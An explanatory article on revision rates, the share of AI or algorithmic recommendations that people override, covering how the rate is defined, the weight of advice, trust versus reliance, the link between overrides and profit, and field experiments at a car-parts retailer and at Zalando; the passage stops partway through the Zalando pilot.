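# Revision rates: how often people override AI recommendations, and what this says about profit

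## What a revision rate counts, and what it leaves out

A revision rate is the share of an AI system's recommendations that a person changes, or overrides, before they take effect. Researchers also call it the override, adjustment or deviation rate. Its complement, the share of recommendations that people follow unchanged, is the adherence rate. The revision rate matters wherever an employee can accept or replace a system's recommendation, such as a retailer's price or order quantity, a loan approval, or a medical diagnosis. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues note that pricing algorithms often still work under human oversight, and that managers can often override their prices by hand.

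The rate is easy to compute from a log of what the system recommended and what the firm then did. It leaves out the reason for each change, its size and whether it increased profit. The rate alone therefore can't show whether staff who override often distrust the system, or whether staff who override rarely add too little for their review to be worth paying for.

### The formula and its denominator

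Write $a_i$ for the recommendation in case $i$ and $f_i$ for the decision that finally takes effect. The indicator $D_i$ equals 1 when $f_i \neq a_i$ and 0 when the two are the same. Over $N$ recommendations, the revision rate is the mean of that indicator:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i$$

If staff change 80 of 1,000 recommended prices, $R$ is 8%. The adherence rate is $1 - R$, provided both use the same $N$.

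The revision rate depends heavily on whether $N$ counts every recommendation the system issued, only those somebody looked at, or only those with which the person disagreed. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), a study from a hospital in Seoul, had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 images of the middle ear, once unaided and again three months later with an AI's prediction in view. In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the unaided diagnosis differed from the AI's, and in 104 of those the clinician's final diagnosis still did not match it. The rejection rate is therefore 20.8% if $N$ counts only disagreements, or 8% if it counts all assessments.

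Even the 8% is too low for the formula above, because it leaves out cases where a clinician had matched the AI unaided but departed from its recommendation three months later. There were at least 33 such cases, in which the clinician and the AI had both been right and the clinician then switched to a wrong answer. Yi and colleagues attribute these switches to the clinicians' own inconsistency over the interval, which seems right, but the final decisions still differed from the recommendations. Including them raises the rate to at least 10.5%.

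The denominator can also reverse a comparison between groups. When they disagreed with the AI, junior residents gave way more readily than professors of otology, rejecting its diagnosis in 20.3% of cases against the professors' 34.2%. Over all assessments, though, the residents rejected it slightly more often (9.6% against 8.7%), because their unaided diagnoses differed from the AI's almost half the time, far more often than the professors' did.

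If people override only where they disagree, the revision rate over all recommendations is the share of cases with a disagreement times the share of disagreements in which the person overrides the system. In Seoul that is 38.4% times 20.8%. A firm whose revision rate falls from one year to the next can't tell from the fall alone which share changed. Staff may have become more willing to accept recommendations they disagree with, or the recommendations may have come closer to what staff would have chosen anyway.

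Dividing by only the recommendations that people looked at requires knowing which ones they looked at. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment on time-critical medical events in which the AI's recommendation appeared at the end of a spoken case description. In 103 of the 306 decisions where the recommendation was correct, participants answered and moved on before it appeared. Anyone using a log of only recommendations and answers would count those 103 decisions as acceptances or overrides depending on whether the two matched, even though participants never saw the recommendation.

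*AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in tumour boards (the meetings at which cancer specialists decide a patient's treatment together), found only one study with usable data. In that study, boards reconsidered the cases where the AI had disagreed with them and changed their recommendation in about half, or about 15% of all cases. The review recommends that future studies report both the share of cases with a disagreement and the share of disagreements in which the board adopts the AI's view.

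### Who answers first

In ordinary English, "revision" can mean a change toward the AI's recommendation, as when those boards changed their decisions, or away from it, as when a manager changes a recommended price.

What a revision means depends on whether the person answers before seeing the AI's suggestion. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a one-step workflow, where the suggestion is on screen from the start, from a two-step workflow, where the person records an answer, sees the suggestion, and then gives a final answer. In the one-step workflow, the person can only revise the AI's recommendation, so a revision departs from the AI. In the two-step workflow, the person revises their own first answer, usually toward the AI's suggestion.

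Their own data come from two-step trials. Online participants read the records of Portuguese university students and predicted which would drop out, 15 cases each, with help from an AI that was right in 11 of the 15. The analysis covers 283 people. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, the participant switched to the AI's answer 42.9% of the time. When the AI agreed, participants changed their answer in only 0.68% of cases.

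The task had only two possible answers, so everyone who initially disagreed with the AI and did not switch ended up contradicting it. The revision rate, as the formula defines it, is therefore 57.1% of disagreements. In the other 42.9%, people switched to the AI's answer, and a reader who didn't know the procedure would mistake these cases for overrides.

Participants were only somewhat selective about when they switched. They switched in 48% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 34% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, roughly what they would have scored by copying the AI every time (about 73%). Written explanations made people much more likely to switch. But with explanations, participants who had no experience of AI switched in 76.7% of disagreements when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. These figures illustrate how a revision rate can change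 a lot while judgement hardly improves, although they come from a descriptive split within an exploratory analysis, so the decimals deserve little weight.

The same data can produce both counts, and a summary could call either one "the revision rate". In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI correctly contradicted the person's first answer in 21% of cases and wrongly contradicted it in 13%. People adopted the right advice 34% of the time and rejected the wrong advice 80% of the time. Together, these figures mean that people switched to the AI's answer in about 10% of all cases and ended with a different answer from the AI's in about 24%.

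Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's recommendation also affects what they do. Spillner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and others in which people who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI. Spillner and colleagues also found that the longer participants had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to switch. A rate from a two-step laboratory task therefore poorly predicts what people will do in a shop where the recommended price is already on the screen.

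"Revision rate" has no standard definition for AI recommendations, and similar terms count different things. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an experiment in which people answered before seeing the AI's answer, defines revising as switching to the AI's answer. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* reports an "alteration rate" of 25.6%, the share of all 500 diagnoses that changed when radiologists worked with the language model DeepSeek-R1, and 81% of those changes were right. The "change rate" in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) counts people who raised or lowered their rating of how ready an AI-written plan and draft was.

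Some papers count revisions to something other than a person's response to a recommended decision. In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), a "revision action" is a reviewer editing their own review after reading an AI's comments on it. In *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, a "diagnostic revision" is a next-day correction of the emergency physician's conclusion. Such corrections followed 5.7% of examinations with AI support and 8.6% of those without, a difference small enough to be chance. A low rate here reflects well on the physician but doesn't show whether the physician followed the AI. Anyone comparing rates across studies first has to establish the starting point, the direction of the change and the denominator in each.

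### How far the decision moves

A one-cent change to a price counts as much toward $R$ as halving it. The size of revision, $|f_i - a_i|$, is the distance between the final decision and the recommendation, in units, money or percent. The two measures may not rise and fall together, which is a reason to publish both. *(De)Noise* (2024), an experiment in which people reconsidered their own judgements about 30 apartments, reports the number of judgements people updated separately from the size of the updates.

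Where the person answers first, a finer measure is available. The weight on advice (most papers write "weight of advice") is the fraction of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the person then moves:

$$w = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Suppose a buyer expects to sell 100 coats, the AI advises 140, and the buyer settles on 110. The buyer has moved 10 of a possible 40, so $w$ is 0.25. The revision rate counts this as one full override, and the size of the revision is 30 coats. If the buyer had seen the 140 from the start, there would be no recorded first answer from which to compute $w$.

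A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. Weights outside that range also occur. A negative weight means the person moved away from the advice, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) interprets as a sign of distrust in the recommendation. The weight is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero, and it can be misleadingly large when the two are close. With a first answer of 100, advice of 101 and a final answer of 103, the weight is 3, even though the person changed their answer by only 3%.

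*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) relates the weight to how precise a person believes the AI is. If the person averages the two estimates according to how precise each seems, then $w = r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the perceived precision of the AI relative to the person's own estimate. The buyer's weight of 0.25 gives $r = 1/3$, so the buyer acts as though the AI were a third as precise. Equal precision gives a weight of one half, which is generally sensible for well-meant advice that is independent of one's own estimate. People usually give advice less weight than that. Across 129 datasets, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found that people moved an average of 32%, 37% and 48% of the way toward the advice when descriptions of the adviser suggested low, neutral and high quality, respectively.

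Averages like these can hide quite different behaviour. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies and separated people who decline the advice, people who adopt it whole and people who settle somewhere in between. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, though the mix varied a lot between studies. If ten buyers have an average weight of 0.5, the revision rate is 100% when all ten go halfway, but 50% when five copy the AI and five ignore it. For quantities and prices, a strict "differs from the recommendation" test will therefore count many people as overriding the AI when they took much of its advice, and an analyst may do better to count only changes above a stated threshold.

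### Trust, reliance and algorithm aversion

Reliance is behavior, the observed use of a system's recommendations, whereas trust is the attitude of expecting the system to help one do the task well. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation given that it differs from their own. They condition on disagreement because a person who already agrees with the AI gives no evidence of relying on it.

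Some researchers have equated revision with trust. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict school pupils' grades, showed them an AI's prediction, and took the shift from first to final answer as the measure of trust. They did this because questionnaires about trust are subjective and people use the scales differently, while a shift in behaviour can at least be observed.

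But experiments that measure both stated trust and reliance show that one can change without the other. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave three groups of 42 people an AI that recognised cities from photographs. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, and only its displayed confidence differed, averaging 60%, 70% or 80%. People adopted its answers at rates of 40%, 57% and 70% respectively, yet the groups' stated trust did not differ significantly in the survey beforehand. With groups of that size, a modest difference in trust could have gone unnoticed, but hardly one large enough to match the 30-point gap in adoption. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study that found the reverse, in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but the label did not change how much they relied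 on it.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even though following it would give better results, so it is narrower than low trust or low reliance. A store manager who doubles an order because a festival has just moved to the street outside is using private information, meaning facts that the manager knows and the algorithm does not. The revision rate includes that override, but it may be a good decision, in which case it is not algorithm aversion.

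Even when people lose by ignoring an algorithm, the cause may not be dislike of algorithms. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, from the journal *Management Science*, says one known cause of deviation is a belief that the algorithm leaves out relevant costs or information. It also describes a banking app that warned customers of a coming overdraft. Many had no reason to doubt the warning but did nothing because their attention was limited, and simpler messages got more of them to act. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to the AI's predictions, and attributes this largely to people's overconfidence in their own information. In most of these cases, a firm's campaign to build trust in the system would address the wrong problem.

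### From revisions to profit

The link between the revision rate and money is a short piece of algebra. Let $\pi_i(x)$ be the profit from case $i$ if decision $x$ takes effect. Compared with always following the AI, the average gain per decision is

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\pi_i(f_i) - \pi_i(a_i)\right]$$

Wherever the person left the recommendation alone, $f_i$ equals $a_i$ and the bracket is zero. Only the revised cases contribute. Call their number $M$, so that $R = M/N$, and the sum becomes

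$$G = \frac{M}{N} \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i:\,D_i=1}\left[\pi_i(f_i) - \pi_i(a_i)\right] = R \times V$$

$V$, the value per revision, is the average profit of the revised decisions minus the average profit the recommendations would have earned in the same cases. Since $R$ is never negative, the sign of the gain depends entirely on $V$.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Correcting a wrong one earns 100, and spoiling a correct one loses 100. A person who revises exactly the 100 wrong ones gains 10,000. A person who revises 100 at random will, on average, correct 10 wrong ones and spoil 90 correct ones, gaining 1,000 and losing 9,000, for a net loss of 8,000. Both people have a revision rate of 10%, but the average value per revision is +100 for the first and −80 for the second.

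If a share $p$ of the revised recommendations were really wrong, each correction earns $g$, and each spoiled decision loses $l$, then the average profit per revision is $V = pg - (1-p)l$, which is positive when $p$ exceeds $l/(g+l)$. With equal stakes, the reviewer has to be right more than half the time. If a correction earned 100 and a needless change cost only 10, the reviewer would break even by being right in one revision out of eleven, and the person revising at random would make a small profit. A frequent reviser can therefore be worth having where needless changes are cheap. Someone who rarely revises can add just as much if each correction earns more: changing 1% of recommendations at a gain of 1,000 each contributes as much as changing 10% at a gain of 100.

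The ear study has real numbers of this kind, measured in correct diagnoses instead of money. Senior and junior residents rejected the AI at fairly similar rates, in 16.0% and 20.3% of their disagreements with it. The seniors reached the right diagnosis in 14 of their 30 rejections, and the juniors in 8 of their 48. All 13 clinicians together were 90.1% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 95% accurate. They therefore made 64 fewer correct diagnoses in 1,300 than if they had always followed the AI. They departed from its advice at least 137 times, so each departure lost at most about half a correct diagnosis on average. However, Yi and colleagues had excluded images on which their two expert annotators disagreed, and a clinician's dissent may be most useful in those cases.

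Guo and colleagues separate two sources of a shortfall like this. They start from an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the AI's recommendation and the person's own. They then compute how well that decision-maker would do if forced to accept the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The drop in performance from this constraint is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The remaining gap between the constrained ideal and the real person is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. If a careful reviewer could recognise the 100 bad recommendations in the example above, the random reviser has no reliance loss. The entire difference of 18,000 is discrimination loss, and no target for the revision rate would recover any of it. Berger and colleagues, who split the problem in a similar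 way, found across their ten datasets that people used the AI's advice too little and were also poor at telling good advice from bad.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) directly examines the quality of overrides by a judge who received recommendations from a risk score on whether to require cash bail from people under arrest. Seeing the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and an analysis by type of recommendation did not show that the judge was overriding the right ones.

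The identity leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time. If each recommendation costs $c$ to check, review pays only when $R \times V$ is larger than $c$. The skilled reviewer in the example gains 10,000 over 1,000 recommendations, so review pays only if checking costs less than 10 per recommendation. The identity also assumes that decisions do not affect one another, but in a shop they often do. A manager who cuts the price of one jacket may take sales from the jacket beside it, and extra stock for one store can leave another short. The sum over revised cases misses any of these effects that appear in rows of the log where $D_i$ is zero.

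$V$ is also much harder to observe than $R$. An ear image has a reference diagnosis, so a researcher can check afterwards whether the AI or the clinician was right. A recommended price has no such reference, and once a manager changes it, nobody can observe the sales it would have brought. Estimating those sales requires a comparison from outside the log, such as an experiment that blocks some overrides at random.

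## Stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer: two experiments with opposite results

A US car-parts retailer ran an experiment with its merchants, the buyers who decide which parts its stores carry. Merchants reduced profit by 5.77% when they overrode the retailer's stocking tool, according to Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020). In a later experiment at a US car-parts chain, merchants' changes increased profit by 4.92%, according to Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025).

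In the 2020 experiment, the removal trial, merchants could refuse to remove a part from a store. In the 2025 experiment, the forecast trial, they could change the demand forecast that an algorithm used to calculate stock levels. Both experiments may have involved the same retailer, since Kesavan and Kushwaha were planning further experiments in 2021 with the retailer from the removal trial, but the published abstracts don't name a company.

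### Blocking merchants' overrides of a removal tool

Car parts are hard to stock because there are so many of them and each sells so rarely. A car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an account of the removal trial by George Mason University, Kushwaha's employer. Stock in this trade turns over only about once a year. Customers need their cars and won't wait for a back order, so the retailer usually loses the sale if it doesn't have the part. Parts that nobody wants can sit on the shelf for years.

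The retailer's tool forecast demand for each part in each store, using data such as local car registrations, the weather and the part's sales history. It then flagged underperforming parts for removal. A merchant could accept the removal or keep the part. Merchants kept the part more than half the time, so the revision rate was above 50%. The retailer wanted to know whether merchants were acting out of pride or on private information.

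To find out, the firm ignored some of the overrides. For each part, it followed the tool in about 15% of the stores, picked at random, and followed the merchant in the rest. The trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 parts. The firm left parts flagged in fewer than 30 stores entirely to the merchants, so the main comparison covers 4,397 parts in 2,815 stores.

This design compares each part with itself in other stores, so differences between popular and unpopular parts can't explain the result. It also means a single store could follow the tool for one part and the merchant for another. The 5.77% is a difference in profit on the parts in the trial, not between whole stores.

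The researchers calculated profit for each part in each store as the margin on the units sold, minus the cost of holding stock:

$$\text{profit} = (\text{price} - \text{cost}) \times \text{units sold} - \text{holding cost} \times \text{units in stock}$$

The retailer put the holding cost at 25% of a part's purchase price. Units left over after a removal could still sell, and the main analysis counts that profit. The tool also did better than the merchants when the researchers used a holding cost of 20% or 30%, and when they ignored the leftover units and gave every removed part a profit of zero. If zero profit was better than the merchants' result, the parts they kept must on average have cost more to hold than they earned.

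Merchants' overrides increased profit by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which are new parts with little or no sales history. They reduced profit for mature and declining products, and because these made up the vast majority of parts, overrides reduced profit on average.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think merchants learned about new parts from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealer, and dealers buy directly from the manufacturers. Manufacturers therefore see early demand that an independent retailer doesn't. According to George Mason University, the researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers exchange such information all the time. The interviews make the explanation plausible, but the trial couldn't test it because it didn't vary merchants' contact with suppliers.

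Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole also found many poor overrides in a non-experimental study of stocking at a car-parts retailer, which they describe in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. In the product category they examined, managers overrode about 48% of a model's stocking recommendations. Overrides that managers probably shouldn't have made accounted for 38% of all decisions, so only about one override in five was justified. At that rate, managers would lose money if a bad override cost as much as a good one saved, but in this trade the two amounts are rarely equal.

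Managers' overrides were more useful for new parts, yet the odds of an override were only 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one. That would raise a revision rate of 48% to about 50%. The revision rate therefore barely depended on a part's age, which was one of the main things that determined whether a revision was worth making. Laboratory work summarised in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* similarly found that people gave an algorithm about the same weight whether or not their private information was valuable.

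Choi and her co-authors also found that pressure from store owners influenced how managers overrode the model. Managers were no more likely to override it for independent stores than for company-owned stores, but 37% of their overrides for independent stores reduced stock, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. Independent owners were more concerned about cash and saw the model as a way of selling them more parts. Managers tended to go along with them and often left out parts that would probably have sold.

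### Letting merchants change the forecast

In the forecast trial, merchants changed the demand forecasts for parts, and an inventory algorithm used the changed forecasts to make stocking decisions. For a comparison group of parts, the algorithm used the original forecasts without human intervention. The *Web Appendix to “Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs”* reports a sample of 17,476 parts from 96 suppliers, handled by 24 merchants. The profit analysis covers 454,252 part-store combinations, or about 26 stores per part. The group averages imply that about one part in seven was in the comparison group.

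Merchants intervened a great deal. Among established parts, which made up 97% of the sample, they changed the forecast for about 80%. The average change was 17% for parts with high gross margins and 13% for those with low ones. (Gross margin here means the previous year's unit sales times the margin per unit, so it measures how much money a part brings in.)

Merchants' increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, with changes averaging 0.32 units and a standard deviation of about 49 units. Most stocking moves in the sample were removals, with the average part added to 5.2 stores and removed from 20.8, but these counts don't separate the merchants' influence from the algorithm's.

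The gain in profit depended heavily on the part. Kesavan and colleagues measured it in standard deviations of profit. For an established, low-margin part from a small supplier, the merchants' involvement added 0.017, which was only weakly distinguishable from zero. The gain was 0.026 larger for high-margin parts, 0.048 larger for parts from large suppliers, and 0.463 larger for growth-stage parts. The researchers think high margins motivate merchants because mistakes on important parts cost more. In their interpretation, a short sales history gives merchants an opportunity to improve on the algorithm, and large suppliers give them the ability to do so. The trial randomised only whether merchants' changes counted, so these explanations for the differences are less certain than the average gain.

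The growth-stage estimate also comes from only 521 parts, of which about 80 would have been in the automated group. The difference was statistically clear, but its exact size could easily differ in another sample.

Differences by margin matter most to a firm deciding how much review to pay for. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the parts by gross margin and divided them into ten equal groups. Merchants increased profit in the top three groups, which supplied 91% of the gross margin. They reduced it slightly in the second, third and fourth groups from the bottom, although the evidence for the second is weak. They had no clear effect in the other four.

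The researchers calculated that reviewing only the top three groups would have produced 106.8% of the gain from reviewing everything, with 30% of the work. They identified the best groups from the same data they used to calculate the gain, so a firm that applied the rule the following year should expect a less favourable result.

The revision rate would have been little help in finding the parts where merchants' involvement increased profit. Merchants changed the forecast for 81.6% of established parts with high margins and 79.1% of those with low margins. Their involvement increased profit by 0.118 standard deviations in the high-margin half but had no detectable effect in the low-margin half. The size of the revisions differed somewhat more than the rate did, but far less than the effect on profit.

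Merchants changed forecasts more often for parts from small suppliers, but they added more profit on parts from large suppliers. They changed the forecasts of 72% to 73% of parts from large suppliers, which implies a rate above 80% for small suppliers. A manager who took frequent overrides as a sign of useful knowledge would have put more reviewing time into the parts where merchants added less profit.

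### Why better forecasts need not mean more profit

Most research on adjustments to forecasts tests whether they improved accuracy. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies where planners adjusted a computer's figures. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

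Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only slightly more than half of products, though results varied between datasets. Upward changes were again more likely to do harm, while downward changes, particularly large ones, usually helped. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative.

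Newer forecasting systems haven't obviously changed this. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes a study in which researchers at KLU (a logistics university in Hamburg) and Eindhoven University of Technology analysed 30 million forecasts from an AI provider and a major European grocer. Planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average, and the planners were again too optimistic.

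None of these results settles whether the changes made money. "Just over half of products" counts a part that sells once a year the same as the chain's bestseller. If the helpful changes fall on the products that bring in most of the profit, a planner could make nearly half the forecasts worse and still be worth employing. Even field experiments have often measured only accuracy. For example, *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) compared different ways of dividing the work between people and AI at a retailer by how accurate the demand forecasts were.

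The forecast trial measured both accuracy and profit. Kesavan and colleagues also worked out when a merchant's change makes a forecast more accurate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error in the algorithm's forecast and $\eta$ the merchant's change. The error after the change is $\varepsilon + \eta$, and its variance is

$$\text{var}(\varepsilon + \eta) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 + 2\,\text{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta)$$

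The merchant's changes always add their own variance, $\sigma_\eta^2$. They reduce the total error variance only if they offset the algorithm's errors enough that $\text{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta) < -\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_\eta^2$. A merchant with real private information can therefore still make the forecast worse if that information is too noisy.

In the trial, the merchants' changes added a variance of 2,361, and the covariance was −2,065, well below the threshold of −1,181. Overall, the changes reduced the error variance by 1,768. On these figures, the merchants also got the size of their changes about right. The best uniform reduction, shrinking every change by an eighth, would have increased the improvement by only about 2%. The merchants did much better than the pooled forecasts would suggest, although totals like these can depend heavily on a few parts with large sales.

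Still, accuracy and profit did not improve together in every group. For growth-stage parts, merchants improved both, with a mean squared error of 2.35 compared with 5.98 for automation. The researchers divided forecasts by the number of stores under review before comparing errors. For established parts overall, the error was practically the same in both groups, at 2.26 and 2.25, even though merchants clearly increased profit on the high-margin half. For large suppliers, merchants earned more profit without a statistically clear improvement in accuracy.

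One reason is that average error gives no extra weight to parts that earn more. The top tenth of parts supplied 62% of the gross margin in the forecast trial. Merchants could make the firm money without changing average accuracy if they improved the forecasts for those parts and slightly worsened the rest. Among established parts, error fell in the high-margin half and rose in the low-margin half, which fits this pattern, though neither change was statistically strong.

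Errors in opposite directions also have different costs. Suppose a store loses 40 in profit for each unit it is short and pays 10 to hold each unsold unit, and demand turns out to be 10. A store that stocked 8 is two units short and loses 80, while a store that stocked 13 has three left over and loses only 30, even though its forecast was less accurate. *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* (2019), from The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, explains that this is why firms may deliberately plan stock to a high quantile of the forecast, a level that demand will probably not exceed, when shortages are much more expensive than surpluses.

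A better forecast may also not change what the store stocks. If the algorithm keeps any part forecast to sell more than five units a year, correcting a forecast from eight to twelve improves accuracy, but the store stocks the part either way.

### Explaining the opposite signs

The two trials differ in several ways at once:

| | Removal trial (2020) | Forecast trial (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants reviewed | The removal of a part from a store | The demand forecast for a part |
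| What an override did | Kept the part in the store | Changed the algorithm's input |
| Direction of overrides | Toward more stock only | Toward more or less stock |
| What the firm randomised | Stores, separately for each part | Parts |
| Comparison group | Removals go ahead | Forecast stays unchanged |
| Parts in the main analysis | 4,397 | 17,476 |
| Revision rate | Over half of recommendations | About 80% of parts |
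| Merchants' average effect on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |

The comparison groups are unlikely to explain the reversal, because both trials compared merchants with full automation. Randomising by store could have distorted the removal trial if customers who found a part missing bought it at another of the chain's stores. Those extra sales would mostly have gone to stores that followed the merchants, making the merchants look better than they were, yet they still did worse than full automation. The two percentages have different bases, so it would be wrong to subtract one from the other and conclude that merchants cost the trade about 1%.

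The difference in period is harder to judge. Between the trials, the algorithm may have become worse at some parts, or merchants may have improved, perhaps by learning from the earlier result. Neither abstract reports a test of this. An improvement in the algorithm would be an odd explanation, since it should leave merchants less to correct and lead them to intervene less. Walton College of Business' *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes a field study with about 575,000 observations from a retailer moving to AI forecasts, in which users made smaller or fewer adjustments as the algorithm improved. Merchants in the forecast trial, however, were still changing about 80% of forecasts.

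Product mix is a better-supported explanation, at least within each trial, because merchants in both did best on parts with little sales history. But growth-stage parts made up only 3% of the forecast trial, and by a rough calculation from the appendix, about 70% of the total gain came from established parts. In the removal trial, merchants had lost money on mature and declining parts, so a different share of new parts can't fully explain the opposite results.

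The kind of established part may matter more. The removal trial covered parts the tool had flagged as underperforming, many of which probably brought in little money. In the forecast trial, merchants added no value on low-margin parts and did slight harm on some of them. If the flagged parts also had low margins, that would help explain why the two trials had opposite results. This is conjecture, because the removal trial's published results don't divide parts by margin.

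The direction of the overrides could also have contributed. In the removal trial, merchants could override the tool only by keeping stock it would have removed, which is like adjusting a forecast upward. Upward adjustments performed worst in both the 2009 study and the pooled data. In the forecast trial, merchants could raise or lower a forecast, and their increases and decreases nearly balanced. An optimistic merchant would do more damage under the removal trial's rules, but neither trial randomised the permitted direction.

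Merchants may do better when they change an algorithm's input than when they replace its output. Suppose a part costs 60 and sells for 100, and holding one in stock costs 15 a year. Stocking it pays if the store expects to sell more than 0.375 a year, because 0.375 times the margin of 40 is 15. The algorithm forecasts 0.2 sales a year and recommends removing the part. The merchant correctly believes the forecast should be 0.3. If the merchant overrides the recommendation, the store keeps the part and loses an expected 3 a year. If the merchant instead changes the forecast to 0.3, the algorithm uses the better forecast, still weighs margin against holding cost, and removes the part.

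Research on forecasting and stock decisions gives this idea some indirect support. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, a theoretical and experimental paper, argues that people's forecasts can improve an algorithm when used as inputs, even if they are less accurate than the algorithm's own. It proposes asking people how far the algorithm should adjust for information it doesn't use, and proves in simplified models that this gives more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast. In eight experiments by Flicker, summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a method that converted managers' forecasts into stock decisions did better than both the managers' own orders and purely algorithmic ones. The method also corrected for bias in the forecasts, so the improvement can't all be credited to asking managers for forecasts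 instead of orders.

*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* compared several ways of combining human judgement with a model's predictions in a laboratory experiment and a field study. A method that repeatedly reweighted the two was more accurate than either adjusting the model's output or using judgement as an input to the model.

The input explanation remains untested for the car-parts trials, because each trial gave merchants only one power, either to change the forecast or to overrule the final stocking decision. To test it, a firm would need to assign similar parts at random, over the same period, to merchants with one power or the other.

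## Price changes at Zalando: experiments that blocked human overrides

Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers, ran two experiments in which it blocked managers' price overrides on a random part of its range. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The pilot covered only overrides that the firm expected to do badly, and blocking them increased profit. The full trial covered all overrides. Blocking them had no clear effect on average profit, but it reduced profit where the firm had expected the overrides to do well.

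In the car-parts removal trial, merchants could override the tool in only one direction, by keeping stock it recommended removing. Similarly, Zalando's managers can lower the algorithm's price but not raise it.

### How managers override the algorithm

Products at Zalando start at full price. Later, an algorithm gives each one a discount of between 0% and 70% and keeps adjusting it. Each week, a forecasting model predicts how many units would sell in each country at 15 discount levels. An optimiser then picks the discounts that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Guardrails, such as a maximum discount and a limit on how far a price can move in a week, protect the firm when a forecast is badly wrong.

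Zalando receives much of its stock at the start of the season and can't reorder it, according to *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (Kunz, Birr and colleagues, 2023). It uses discounts mainly to avoid having too much left at the end, so the model forecasts 26 weeks ahead.

Each category manager looks after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear. They see the algorithm's prices and can propose deeper discounts, usually once a week. Pricing managers then approve or reject the proposals for each country in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall discount level suits the country's targets, not whether any single price makes sense.

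In interviews, category managers said they often step in when a new trend has left a product selling worse than expected and stock is building up. The model can't easily use this kind of private information. Some managers also distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't see how it calculated its prices.

Overrides covered about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. Overridden products therefore brought in more revenue than average but earned less than half as much profit per euro of revenue as the rest. Discounts lower the margin, and managers may have picked products that would have earned little at any price, so these figures don't show that the overrides reduced profit.

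### The pilot: blocking the overrides expected to do worst

To limit the risk to the business, the firm ranked overrides by their predicted effect on the profit margin and used only the bottom half. The 15-day pilot covered 32,897 products in 12 countries, for a total of 124,923 listings (a listing is one product in one country).

The firm grouped similar listings into 5,593 clusters, so that close substitutes would mostly get the same treatment. It then sorted the clusters into sets of 32 with similar revenue and blocked overrides for half the clusters in each set. Category managers didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't change their proposals in response.

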